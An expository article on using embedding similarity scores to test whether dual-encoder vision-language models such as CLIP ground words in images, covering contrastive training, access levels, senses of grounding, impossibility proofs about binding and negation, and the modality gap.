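# Testing whether vision-language models connect words to images using embedding similarity

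## What similarity tests measure and what grounding means

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. One widely used family, the dual encoders, pairs a neural network for images with one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both lists have the same length, so they can be treated as arrows drawn from the same point, and a smaller angle between the arrows gives a higher similarity score. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known dual encoder, and SigLIP is a later one. People use these scores to search photo collections with a typed phrase and to sort pictures under written labels.

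Researchers have also used these scores to test whether a model connects a word to the thing it names in a picture, which they usually call grounding. Many rely on black-box tests, in which they supply images and texts and read the outputs without inspecting the network's internals. How much such a test can show depends on what the score measures and on which of several quite different meanings of "grounding" the researchers have in mind.

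### How a dual encoder works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned too slowly. They gave CLIP the easier task of matching each image in a batch to the whole text that came with it.

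A training step starts with N matching pairs. The image network encodes the N images, the text network encodes the N texts, and the program scales every embedding to length one. It then computes the cosine of the angle between each image and each text. For vectors of length one this cosine equals the dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which gives just over a billion cosines per step, and only 32,768 of them belong to real pairs. Training adjusts both networks so that the cosines of the real pairs rise and the others fall. Writing s<sub>ij</sub> for the cosine between image i and text j, the quantity that training makes as small as possible is

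$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the share that image i's own caption takes among all the captions in the batch. The second is the share that text i's own image takes among all the images. The temperature τ controls how much small differences between cosines count, and CLIP learns it along with the model's other parameters, starting from 0.07. This kind of loss is called a contrastive loss.

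The formula only compares cosines, so raising every cosine in the batch by the same amount would not change L. Training therefore never sets a value above which a picture and a text "match". Image and text embeddings also tend to occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap), which is another reason to distrust raw values. The comparisons are limited to the items in the batch. A batch of 32,768 texts from the web will rarely include a caption that differs from the right one only by two swapped colours, so a network can probably do well in training without telling the two apart.

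The two networks also work separately. The image network never receives the caption, so it outputs the same vector for a picture no matter what text someone later compares with it.

### A score worked by hand

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones to show the arithmetic. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere on a grey floor, the image network outputs (2, 1, 2) before scaling. For the text "a red cube and a blue sphere", the text network outputs (1, 2, 2). The dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8 / (3×3), or about 0.889.

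A second caption, "a dog on a beach", has the vector (2, −2, 1). Its length is also 3, its dot product with the picture is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, and the cosine is about 0.444. The first caption has a higher cosine, so it is chosen. This choice is zero-shot because the model was not trained on labelled examples of this task, and the captions serve as the labels. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an earlier image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million examples it was trained on.

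Programs often convert the cosines into percentages using the same fractions as in the loss. With τ at 0.07, the cube caption gets 99.8% and the dog caption 0.2%. These percentages only compare the two captions with each other. If the picture showed a bicycle, one of the captions would still get the higher percentage, perhaps one similar to 99.8%.

Suppose a third caption, "a blue cube and a red sphere", has the vector (2, 2, 1). Its dot product with the picture's vector is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the cosine is again 0.889. The two cube captions have different embeddings but the same similarity to the picture, so a tester who receives only the scores cannot distinguish them.

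### Score, vector and weight access

How much a tester can find out depends on what the model's owner hands over.

| Level of access | What the tester receives | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Score access | One number for each image-text pair | Comparing captions for an image, or images for a caption |
| Vector access | The embeddings themselves | Computing the scores, comparing texts with texts, training a simple classifier on the embeddings |
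| Weight access | The whole network | Reading inner layers, computing gradients, changing parts of the network and watching the output |

CLIP is open at all three levels because Radford and colleagues published its code and trained weights, but most programs built on a dual encoder use only the first level, the similarity score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this single number as the interface that CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 offer for matching, and notes that developers increasingly use it to steer structured searches. For their own analysis of CLIP, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues used the second level, the text embeddings, which allowed a split that can't be read directly from scores. They divided the embedding of a query of the form "neither umbrella nor person" into a part made up of the embeddings for "an umbrella" and "a person", and a remainder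 that carries whatever "neither" and "nor" contribute.

Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, are closed. In *CV-Probes*, Benova, Gregor and Gatt (2024) could test GPT-4o only through its written answers because its weights and architecture are not available.

Hosted embedding services run the encoders on a company's own machines, and customers send in pictures and phrases. These services can provide either of the first two levels of access. If a service returns embeddings, the customer has vector access and can compute every score themselves. If it returns a match value for each pair, the customer has score access. A photo search that returns only an ordered list of pictures provides less than score access, because the tester learns which picture scored higher but not by how much. An outside auditor, or a customer checking whether a search product handles the word "no" correctly, may never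 get more access than these services provide. Score-only tests can also be useful for open models, because the same test runs unchanged on every dual encoder.

### Four claims about the cube and the sphere

The claim that a model "grounds" the word "cube" can mean at least four things, and the picture of the red cube and the blue sphere helps distinguish them.

*Content matching*, the weakest, means that a word scores higher with an image it fits than with one it does not. For example, "a cube" scores higher with this picture than with a picture of a sphere alone. A common measure is the probability that an image with the object scores higher than an image without it, where 50% is chance. For object categories in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, Alshehri and colleagues put this probability at 88% for one version of CLIP. That is good evidence of content matching but little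 evidence of which part of the picture affects the score. The score for "a cube" might depend on the cube, but it might also depend on the grey floor and clean lighting of computer-drawn scenes, if cubes in the training images usually appeared with those.

*Regional reliance*, which means that the score for a word depends on the part of the image the word names, rules that out. Covering the cube with a patch should lower the score for "a cube", while covering an equal area of floor should hardly change it. A dual encoder outputs one vector for the whole picture, which doesn't show what each region contributed, so a tester with score access has to find out by changing the picture.

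*Binding* means attaching each attribute or role to the right object. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) explains it with the same shapes. The image stays the same, "red cube and blue sphere" is changed to "blue cube and red sphere", and the test is whether the true caption gets the higher cosine. Both captions contain the same words, so a model that treats a text as an unordered set of words (a "bag of words") will score them alike, as the invented vectors above did. Regional reliance does not guarantee binding. Covering the cube could lower the score for "cube", and covering anything red could lower the score for "red", but the two captions could still tie.

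*Internal use* means that the model's computation relies on the link between word and image content to produce the output. A model can score the true caption above the swapped one without relying on this link. For example, the phrasing of "a red cube and a blue sphere" might place it closer to most image embeddings than the swapped caption, so that it would score higher with any picture, whatever its colours.

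Conversely, the image embedding may hold the cube's colour in a form that a simple classifier can read, while the cosine with a caption does not use it. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of test. They compared captions by cosine, which needs only scores, and they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on each network's embeddings, which needs the vectors. A poor result on the cosine test alone does not show whether the information is missing or the score fails to use it. Even a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the embedding. To show that the network uses it, a researcher normally has to change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as expected, which requires access to the weights.

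### Grounding as philosophers use the word

In philosophy and cognitive science, the grounding problem is the more basic question of how a symbol comes to mean anything. Stevan Harnad posed it in 1990, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, with the case of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every unknown sign leads only to more unknown signs. He proposed building symbols up from representations that derive from the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, extend the problem to networks that compute with vectors. They distinguish five senses of grounding and treat referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about, as fundamental. The other four connect representations to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what speakers have in common, or to a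 store of facts. In the final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), referential grounding has two conditions. A state of the system must carry information about the thing through some causal route, however long, and a history of selection, which training can provide, must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The four claims bear on this only in part. Content matching and regional reliance bear on the first condition because they concern whether the score varies with what the picture shows. No score shows a selection history. One could argue that contrastive training supplies one, since it keeps whatever helps match pictures with texts, but that argument depends on knowing how the model was trained, and a similarity test adds little to it. A cosine is also a relation between two vectors, and Coelho Mollo and Millière object that grounding vectors in other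 vectors leaves open how any of them come to be about anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a post on the Brains Blog, they write that even a model that takes in pixels needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns among pixels.

Harnad sets a stricter standard in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), his reply to the preprint. He holds that a word is directly grounded only for a system that can recognise and manipulate its referent in the world. A dual encoder manipulates nothing, so it would fail this standard however well it scored on similarity tests. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the sense that matters and considers the problem unsolved. Testing the four claims does not require taking a side in this dispute, and passing the tests would not settle it.

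### Models that write answers

Many models that accept images generate text rather than working as dual encoders. Benova and colleagues describe a common design in which a smaller network connects an image network to a large language model. Such models do not normally provide a score for how well an image and a caption match.

Benova and colleagues tested whether models can tell a woman who begs in the street from a woman who merely sits there with a cup. Several of their models compute a probability that a caption fits an image. For LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-4o, the researchers instead put the question in a prompt and recorded the written answer, and they warn against comparing the two kinds of result. A written "yes" depends on the picture, but also on the wording of the question and on what the language model has learned from text alone. The computed probabilities also differ from a cosine similarity.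 In ALBEF, one of the models they tested, image and text features interact across several layers before the model computes a probability, whereas a dual encoder combines them only in the final dot product.

Similarity tests therefore apply directly to, at most, the image encoder of a text-writing model. If that encoder is the image half of a published dual encoder, a tester can pair it with its original text encoder and run any of the tests on the pair. The result may not apply to the complete model, because the language model need not receive the image through the same single vector. BLIP2, for instance, extracts image features with 32 learned query vectors, which may capture details that the cosine similarity misses.

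## What can be inferred from similarity scores in principle

A tester who can query a dual encoder without limit can learn nearly as much from its similarity scores as from its embeddings, but can't learn from the scores how the network computes them. Some researchers have argued that no training could make such scores handle binding or negation correctly, but their proofs depend on assumptions that a dual encoder need not satisfy.

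### What a table of cosines fixes

Suppose a tester has the cosine between every pair in a collection of embeddings, all of length one. If the embeddings x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> form the columns of a matrix X, the table of cosines is G = XᵀX. Any other collection with the same table is a rotated or reflected copy of this one. To see why, choose any weights c<sub>i</sub> and add up the weighted embeddings. The squared length of the sum is

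$$\Big\|\sum_i c_i x_i\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}c_i c_j G_{ij}$$

The right-hand side contains only weights and cosines. If y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n</sub> have the same cosines as the x's, any weighted sum of the y's has the same length as the sum of the x's with the same weights. The linear map that sends each x<sub>i</sub> to y<sub>i</sub> therefore preserves all lengths, which makes it a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two.

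The table is therefore enough to answer any question about distances, clusters, or whether a flat boundary separates one group of embeddings from another, but not to determine what any single coordinate encodes. A claim such as "the 37th number encodes redness" could be true of one collection but false of its rotated copy. In the invented example of the red cube and the blue sphere, both captions scored 0.889 with the picture. The captions' cosine with each other is also 0.889 rather than 1, so a full table would show that their embeddings differ.

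Score access gives similarities only between images and texts, not between two images or two texts. If the text embeddings are the rows of a matrix T and the image embeddings are the columns of V, the scores are S = TV. For any invertible matrix A, the product (TA⁻¹)(AV) gives the same scores, and A can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this kind of freedom can make cosines arbitrary. They studied linear recommender models, which predict users' choices by multiplying user vectors by item vectors. For example, two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises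 to 0.8. If training depends only on the predictions, it gives no reason to prefer either cosine.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem does not arise for models such as CLIP, which scale their embeddings to length one during training, because stretching the space would change those lengths. Bouhsine claims to prove this for any set of items that spans the space, which is too strong. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both keep length one if their first coordinates are multiplied by 1.374 and their second by 0.707, but their cosine changes from −0.28 to 0.36.

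With enough texts, the conclusion does hold. Stretching by A replaces the squared length of a text embedding t by tᵀBt, where B = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ. If every text embedding keeps length one, each gives an equation tᵀ(B − I)t = 0, where I is the identity matrix. In d dimensions, the symmetric matrix B − I has d(d+1)/2 free entries, so that many independent equations force it to be zero. A can then only rotate or reflect. For 512 dimensions, this takes 131,328 suitably varied texts, along with images that span the space. A tester with that many exact scores could recover the cosines between images and between texts without seeing any embeddings.

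Steck and colleagues' objection concerns cosines between two images or two texts, which CLIP's loss does not compute. It does not apply to a dual encoder's image-text cosine, because training adjusts that cosine. Fixing the length of the embeddings keeps image-image and text-text cosines from being arbitrary, but it doesn't guarantee that they track any similarity a person would recognise.

### Recovering an embedding from its scores

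Far fewer texts are enough to determine a single image's embedding v. If the matrix T of text embeddings has as many linearly independent rows as v has numbers, the scores s = Tv determine v, because v = T⁻¹s.

If an image has embedding v = (0.6, 0.8) and two texts have embeddings t<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and t<sub>2</sub> = (0.8, 0.6), the similarity scores are 0.6 and 0.8×0.6 + 0.6×0.8 = 0.96. These scores and the text embeddings determine v. Its first coordinate is the first score, 0.6, and its second is (0.96 − 0.8×0.6)/0.6 = 0.8.

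This also covers linear probes. A probe computes w·v + b for some weights w and a constant b. Substituting v = T⁻¹s gives

$$w\cdot v+b=\big((T^{-1})^{\top}w\big)\cdot s+b$$

which is a linear probe on the scores. In the example, a probe that reads the second coordinate of v has weights (0, 1). The same probe on the scores has weights (−4/3, 5/3), and it returns −0.8 + 1.6 = 0.8. The tester does not need to know T, because a probe trained directly on the scores can find the new weights by itself. Training methods that penalise large weights may favour different probes in the two versions, but any classification that one version can express, the other can too.

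Koishigarina and colleagues needed the embedding vectors for their probes. A tester who has only similarity scores could run an equivalent test on CLIP's image embeddings by scoring each image against 512 texts whose embeddings are linearly independent. So even if an image scores low with one caption, the full list of scores may still contain the information.

In practice, texts with similar embeddings limit how accurately a tester can reconstruct the image embedding. If t<sub>2</sub> were (0.9998, 0.02), it would point almost the same way as t<sub>1</sub>, and the exact scores would be 0.6 and about 0.616. If a service rounded them to 0.60 and 0.62, the tester would compute (0.62 − 0.9998×0.6)/0.02, or about 1.01, for a coordinate whose true value is 0.8. Dividing by 0.02 magnifies the rounding error of 0.004 fifty times. Captions on related subjects tend to have similar embeddings, so 512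 of them may be linearly independent and still give an unusable reconstruction. A tester can reduce the error by using more texts, more varied texts and scores with more decimal places.

Some services return percentages instead of cosines. The conversion loses a constant common to all the captions for an image, but the difference between two cosines is still the temperature τ times the logarithm of the ratio of their percentages. One additional text makes up for the lost constant. If τ is unknown, only the scale of the result is undetermined.

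### Networks that no score can tell apart

Similarity scores cannot distinguish two networks that return the same output for every input, even if the networks work differently inside. Suppose network A contains a unit that responds to red cubes, and its output layer takes input from that unit. Network B has the same unit and an exact duplicate, but its output layer takes input only from the duplicate. The two networks give every picture the same embedding. Switching off the original unit changes A's output but not B's, so A uses that unit and B does not.

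A more extreme case is a program that looks up each embedding in a stored table of what CLIP would return for every possible picture and text. It would match CLIP on every similarity test without any step that processes a cube or a colour. Nobody could build such a table, but the example shows why testing more images cannot establish what a network uses internally without some assumption about how it works.

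This problem does not affect claims about content matching, regional reliance or binding in the scores, because those claims are about how outputs vary with inputs, which is the same in the two networks. Scores can also provide evidence against internal use. If recolouring the cube never changed the score for any caption, the network could not be using the cube's colour to produce its scores.

### Arguments that CLIP-like spaces must fail

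*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) gives an early proof that CLIP's scores cannot follow the rules of logic if a true description must have a cosine of exactly 1 with the image and a false one exactly −1. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and −1 means that they point opposite ways. "A cat or a dog" is true of both a cat picture and a dog picture, so both pictures must point the same way as that text and as each other. But "a cat" is true of the cat picture and false of the dog picture, so it must point the same way as one and the opposite way from the other, which is impossible if the two pictures point the same way.

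Brody calls this a limiting case and leaves open what happens if true descriptions only need a cosine close to 1. Contrastive training does not require even a cosine close to 1, because it only compares cosines. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.707 with each. That is enough to rank "a cat or a dog" above "a horse" for a picture of either animal.

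Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, set much weaker requirements. They imagine encoders that can place every image and text anywhere on the unit sphere, so any contradiction would hold however the encoders were trained. They claim in the abstract that no such space can represent any two of basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation at once, but their proofs pair basic content with each of the other three.

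Write i(x) for the embedding of an image of object x, t(x) for the text naming it, and i(x<sub>a</sub>) for an image of x with attribute a, such as a colour. Condition 1.1, on basic content, is

$$i(x)\cdot t(x)>i(x)\cdot t(y),\qquad i(x,y)\cdot t(x)>i(x,y)\cdot t(z)$$

In words, an image of a cube must fit "cube" better than "sphere", and an image of a cube and a sphere must fit "cube" better than the name of an absent object. Condition 1.2 requires two images of the same object in different colours or places to be more alike than images of different objects. Condition 2, on binding, has three parts. Images of an object in two colours must not have identical embeddings (2.1). An image of a red object must be closer to "red" than an image of the same object in another colour is (2.2). Swapping the colours of two objects must change the image's embedding (2.3).

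From condition 1.1, Kang and colleagues derive a lemma that the embedding of a two-object image must be the sum of the single-object embeddings, scaled to length one:

$$i(x,y)=\frac{i(x)+i(y)}{\|i(x)+i(y)\|}$$

They then add colours. Because of condition 1.2, they write i(x<sub>a</sub>) as (1 − δ)i(x) + v, where δ is small and v is the change due to the colour. They make what they call a strong assumption, v = p·t(a), under which "red" adds the same vector to a car as to a ball. The sum for a red car and a black ball then has terms for car, ball, red and black. A black car and a red ball give the same sum, so condition 2.3 fails.

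### From an inequality to an optimum

The lemma does not follow from condition 1.1, because the condition is an inequality that many vectors satisfy. Kang and colleagues replace the condition with an optimisation problem in which i(x,y) must be as close as possible to the two objects present and as far as possible from all the others. The optimisation also uses cosines between images, whereas condition 1.1 compares images with texts.

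The inequality allows images of the same two shapes to have different embeddings. Suppose "cube", "sphere" and "cone" have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each single-object image has the same embedding as its word. An image at (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.8 with "cube", 0.6 with "sphere" and 0 with "cone". This satisfies condition 1.1, as does an image at (0.6, 0.8, 0), although the lemma puts every image of a cube and a sphere at (0.707, 0.707, 0). The image of a red cube and a blue sphere could have one of these two embeddings, and the image of a blue cube and a red sphere could have the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, which is below 1, as condition 2.3 requires.

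Even as an optimisation problem, the lemma needs another assumption, that all the object embeddings sum to roughly zero. Kang and colleagues use this to derive their formula, on the grounds that random vectors are spread symmetrically. But the sum of M perpendicular unit vectors has length √M. With 512 such vectors, the cosine between the true optimum and the formula's answer is only about 0.06. The formula is exact if the object embeddings are evenly spaced so that they sum to zero, which the paper's supplement assumes in its proof about negation.

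### A toy space that binds colours to objects

The assumption about colours matters more, because a space can satisfy the lemma and still bind colours to objects. One such space has a coordinate for each object and a coordinate for each object-colour pair, such as "red cube". An image of a red cube has 0.707 in each of the "cube" and "red cube" coordinates and zeros elsewhere. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere has 0.5 in each of four coordinates: "cube", "sphere", "red cube" and "blue sphere". This is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled to length one, as in the lemma. Captions have the same vectors as the images they describe. The word "cube" alone has 1 in its own coordinate, and the word "red" is spread equally over the coordinates of all the red objects.

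The correct caption for the red cube and the blue sphere shares all four coordinates with the image, so it scores 4 × 0.25 = 1. The swapped caption shares only the "cube" and "sphere" coordinates, so it scores 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If separate coordinates for "red" and "blue" replace the coordinates for color-object pairs, both captions score 1.

With ten objects, the toy space satisfies conditions 1 and 2 as follows.

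| Condition | Requirement | Cosines in the toy space |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, one object | A cube image fits "cube" better than "sphere" | 0.707 against 0 |
| 1.1, two objects | A cube-and-sphere image fits "cube" better than "cone" | 0.5 against 0 |
| 1.2, colour | A red cube is closer to a blue cube than to a sphere | 0.5 against 0 |
| 1.2, place | A cube in two places is more alike than a cube and a sphere | 1 against 0 |
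| 2.1 | A red cube and a blue cube have different embeddings | 0.5, below 1 |
| 2.2 | A red cube is closer to "red" than a blue cube is | 0.224 against 0 |
| 2.3 | Exchanging the colours changes the embedding | 0.5, below 1 |

The weights need not be equal. If the pair coordinates account for only a share w of each vector's squared length, the swapped caption scores 1 − w. When w is 0.02, it scores 0.98, which is still below the correct caption's score of 1, so a small effect of colour does not rule out binding.

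Kang and colleagues tested whether their result holds when the effect of colour is not exactly p·t(a). They added random noise vectors in a simulation, and the two images still had a cosine of about 1. But Condition 2.3 only requires the cosine to be below 1, and random noise is a poor model of a component that appears exactly when a cube is red. Their proof therefore covers spaces in which a colour has the same effect on every object's embedding, not every CLIP-like space.

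The toy space uses hand-assigned vectors, so it does not show that a network could learn to compute them from pixels. Each new pair also needs its own coordinate, so with six colours, 512 dimensions have room for 73 objects.

### Spatial relations and negation

The proof about spatial relations makes the same move from inequalities to an optimum. It uses three pictures of the same two objects. Picture A shares the objects' location in the frame with picture B and their left-right relation with picture C, so its embedding should be fairly close to both. Kang and colleagues compute the layout part of each embedding by adding the embeddings of texts that fit the picture and subtracting those of texts that don't. This makes the layout parts of B and C exact opposites, so A's layout part cannot be close to both. Without the subtraction, the contradiction disappears. If the text embeddings are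 perpendicular, A's layout part has a cosine of 0.82 with B's and 0.58 with C's, and each picture still scores higher with the texts that fit it.

Condition 4 covers negation. It requires "not x" to be further from "x" than other texts are, and further from an image of x than the name of another object is. It also requires "not x" and "not y" to be closer to each other than "x" and "y" are, since many images fit both negated texts. Kang and colleagues again find an optimum, which puts "not x" exactly opposite the image of x. The cosine between "not chair" and "not penguin" is then the same as the cosine between "chair" and "penguin", which violates the last requirement.

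Adding one direction n, perpendicular to all the object texts and shared by all negated texts, avoids this. Let the object texts be perpendicular to each other, with t(not x) = (n − t(x))/√2 and i(x) = 0.8t(x) + 0.6n. A dog image then scores 0.8 with "dog", 0.42 with "not cat", 0 with "cat" and −0.14 with "not dog". The cosine between "not cat" and "not dog" is 0.5, while that between "cat" and "dog" is 0. These texts satisfy condition 1 and every inequality in condition 4. Condition 4 is a weak requirement, and Kang and colleagues themselves describe it as a very relaxed interpretation of negation. Their proof does not show that models must fail on negated queries, although real models often do.

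As experimental support, Kang and colleagues also trained a small network to score image-text pairs from CLIP's two output vectors. It got 25.4% on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where chance is 25%. A second small network, given the cosines between every word fragment and every image patch, got 62.6%. This suggests either that CLIP's output vectors hold little spatial information in an easily usable form, or that the roughly 20,000 training samples were too few to extract it. Either way, the result applies only to the vectors CLIP learned, not to all those a dual encoder could learn.

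### What remains of the impossibility claim

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) responds to Kang and colleagues and finds no general obstacle to binding. Its requirements differ from theirs and leave out spatial relations and negation. For each image, its own caption must score higher than any other scene's caption by a fixed margin, and every object present must score higher than every object absent. Both requirements can be met if no scene has more objects than half the number of dimensions, which is 256 objects for 512 dimensions. The proof gives each image the same vector as its caption, so the right caption scores 1 and every other caption scores less. This is close to a lookup table, but it shows that any proof of impossibility must add an assumption.

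Lo also analyses a more compact variant of the toy space. Each object and each colour gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and multiplying an object's list by a colour's, number by number, gives the vector for the pair, so even a pair that never appeared in training has a vector. In a scene with k objects, these pair vectors separate the right caption from a swapped one by about 2/k, but they can't be used to identify which objects are present. Adding each object's own list makes this possible but halves the gap to about 1/k, which for two objects is 0.5, the same as in the toy space. Because the constants in Lo's proof are loose, the proof requires around 100,000 dimensions for two-object scenes drawn from 30 objects and 30 colours. The evidence that the construction works in spaces of CLIP's size therefore comes from simulations.

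Binding does become impossible if the text encoder treats a caption as a bag of words, because no image encoder can then separate a caption from its swapped version. Lo considers this the true core of the claim that CLIP cannot bind. More generally, if t and t′ are the embeddings of two captions, then for any image embedding v of length one,

$$|v\cdot t-v\cdot t'|\le\|t-t'\|$$

so the distance between the captions limits the gap between their scores. Lo measured this distance in 18 published models for 675 caption pairs such as "a red car and a blue dog" and its swap. The model averages range from 0.195 to 0.321, with 0.237 for one version of CLIP. The real text encoders therefore do separate swapped captions. A model that scores them alike does so because the image embedding hardly varies along the direction in which the captions differ.

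A stricter limit applies to nested descriptions, at least in one family of codes. If an encoder averages the vectors of a phrase's b parts at every level of nesting, each level divides the effect of a swap by b. After D levels the gap is 2/b<sup>D</sup>, or 0.25 for three levels with two parts each. Lo estimates that in 512 dimensions, random overlaps between vectors hide this gap beyond two to four levels. The proof for a finite number of dimensions is still missing one step, and the limit might not apply to encoders that work differently.

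Training may not find an embedding space that binds colours to objects, even if one exists. Lo analyses a simplified contrastive loss with one wrong caption per image. Let π be the rate at which the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the right one, and π′ the rate at which a random caption happens to contain the same words. Ignoring which colour goes with which object then raises the loss by at most (π + π′) log 2, plus a term that becomes tiny when the other captions are easy to reject. If the two rates add up to one in 10,000, the first term is about 0.00007. The exact bound does not carry over to CLIP, which compares each image with 32,767 wrong captions and so gives swaps more chances to appear.

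*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for unlimited training data. Under its assumptions about how images and captions arise, some text encoders reach the same optimum as a correct one but cannot tell a true caption from one with swapped, replaced or added words. Lo finds instead that the best possible scorer does bind, but that binding barely lowers the loss. On either account, a low training loss is not evidence of binding. In Lo's simplified setting, getting every pairing backwards would also raise the loss only slightly, by roughly π times the average gap between right and swapped captions, so a well-trained model could score below chance on swapped captions.

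## Patterns in large collections of unedited images and captions

Proofs about what a dual encoder could represent don't show what trained models do. The easiest way to find out is to score thousands of existing photographs and captions and look for patterns. Testers don't have to edit pictures or write false captions, and the photographs resemble those that people search in practice. The weakness is that many features of the images and captions vary together. For example, captions that mention food often accompany close-ups, so if those captions score higher, a tester can't tell whether the mention of food or the close-up is responsible.

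### Why a score of 0.28 means little on its own

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured where CLIP places 5,000 photographs and their captions from COCO. They named the modality gap and found that the centres of the image and text regions were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius one. Both regions were narrow. Random pairs of photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, and random pairs of captions 0.51, whereas vectors spread evenly in all directions would average 0.

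These numbers also give a typical score for a photograph and a caption that have nothing to do with each other. In a large group, the average cosine between members is the squared length of the group's centre. If μ<sub>I</sub> and μ<sub>T</sub> are the centres of the images and the texts, then

$$\|\mu_I-\mu_T\|^2=\|\mu_I\|^2+\|\mu_T\|^2-2\,\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$$

so 0.82² = 0.47 + 0.51 − 2μ<sub>I</sub>·μ<sub>T</sub>, and μ<sub>I</sub>·μ<sub>T</sub> is about 0.15. Provided that all three measurements describe the same embeddings, this is the average score over all combinations of photograph and caption, nearly all of them mismatched. A score of 0.28 between a photograph and a caption is therefore well above average, but the same cosine between two photographs would be well below it.

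The gap also lowers the highest score a true pair can reach. If the same vector of length 0.82 separated every caption from its photograph, every true pair would score 1 − 0.82²/2, or 0.66, no matter how well the caption matched the photograph.

Typical cosines also differ between models. *Investigating Anisotropy in Visual Grounding under Controlled Counterfactual Perturbations* (Lombardo, Maiorana and colleagues, 2026) compares the text encoders of two programs that draw a box around whatever a phrase describes. For random pairs of captions, the middle 60% of the cosines ran from 0.30 to 0.46 in the encoder based on CLIP, and from 0.81 to 0.97 in the one based on BERT, an older language model. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore be unusually high for the CLIP-based encoder but unusually low for the other.

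Score differences of a few hundredths can still matter a great deal. CLIP's temperature falls to 0.01 during training. At that value, a caption that scores 0.05 higher than another gets a percentage about 148 (e<sup>5</sup>) times as large. Anything that shifts scores by that much can decide which caption ranks first, even if it is unrelated to what the picture shows.

### Where the gap comes from

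Liang and colleagues traced the gap between image and text embeddings to the start of training. A network with random weights already confines its outputs to a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. The contrastive loss then keeps the two cones apart. When they trained a small model from the usual random start, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, reducing the gap to 0.04, training widened it to 0.75. The random start therefore makes the gap larger, but a gap can form without it.

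Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two image networks without any text. The networks had identical starting weights and were trained on pairs of randomly rotated, cropped and noisy versions of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated as soon as training began. They argue that CLIP's loss pushes images away from the wrong texts but never from other images, so moving all the images away from all the texts is an easy way to lower it. Adding comparisons within each group reduced the gap. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, had also produced a gap in an earlier simulation after removing the causes proposed until then, and suggested calling it a "contrastive gap".

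In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain why training can stop before the gap closes. The loss is nearly zero whenever each image is clearly closer to its own caption than to any other, even if one fixed displacement separates all the images from all the captions. In their analysis, training starts from two tight, separate clusters and first flattens each along the line that joins them. Once no variation is left along that line, and each image has exactly one nearest caption and each caption exactly one nearest image, the loss does not move the clusters closer together.

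Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the gap arises because a photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, so the image network cannot predict which details it will need to match. To test this, they drew digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, and wrote captions that always named the digit but listed only some of the other properties. The more properties the captions listed, the smaller the gap became. When the captions listed them all, training closed the gap even if it started wide. In CLIP models trained on web captions, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

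This seems to contradict Mager and colleagues' result, where both networks had the same kind of input and neither had more information, but their random rotations and noise also gave each network details that the other could not predict. A low temperature and a loss that compares only across the two groups seem to be enough to produce a gap, and incomplete captions widen it. None of these causes depends on whether a particular word fits a particular picture, so a tester should treat the gap as an offset to remove, not evidence against grounding.

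### Objects, positions and printed words

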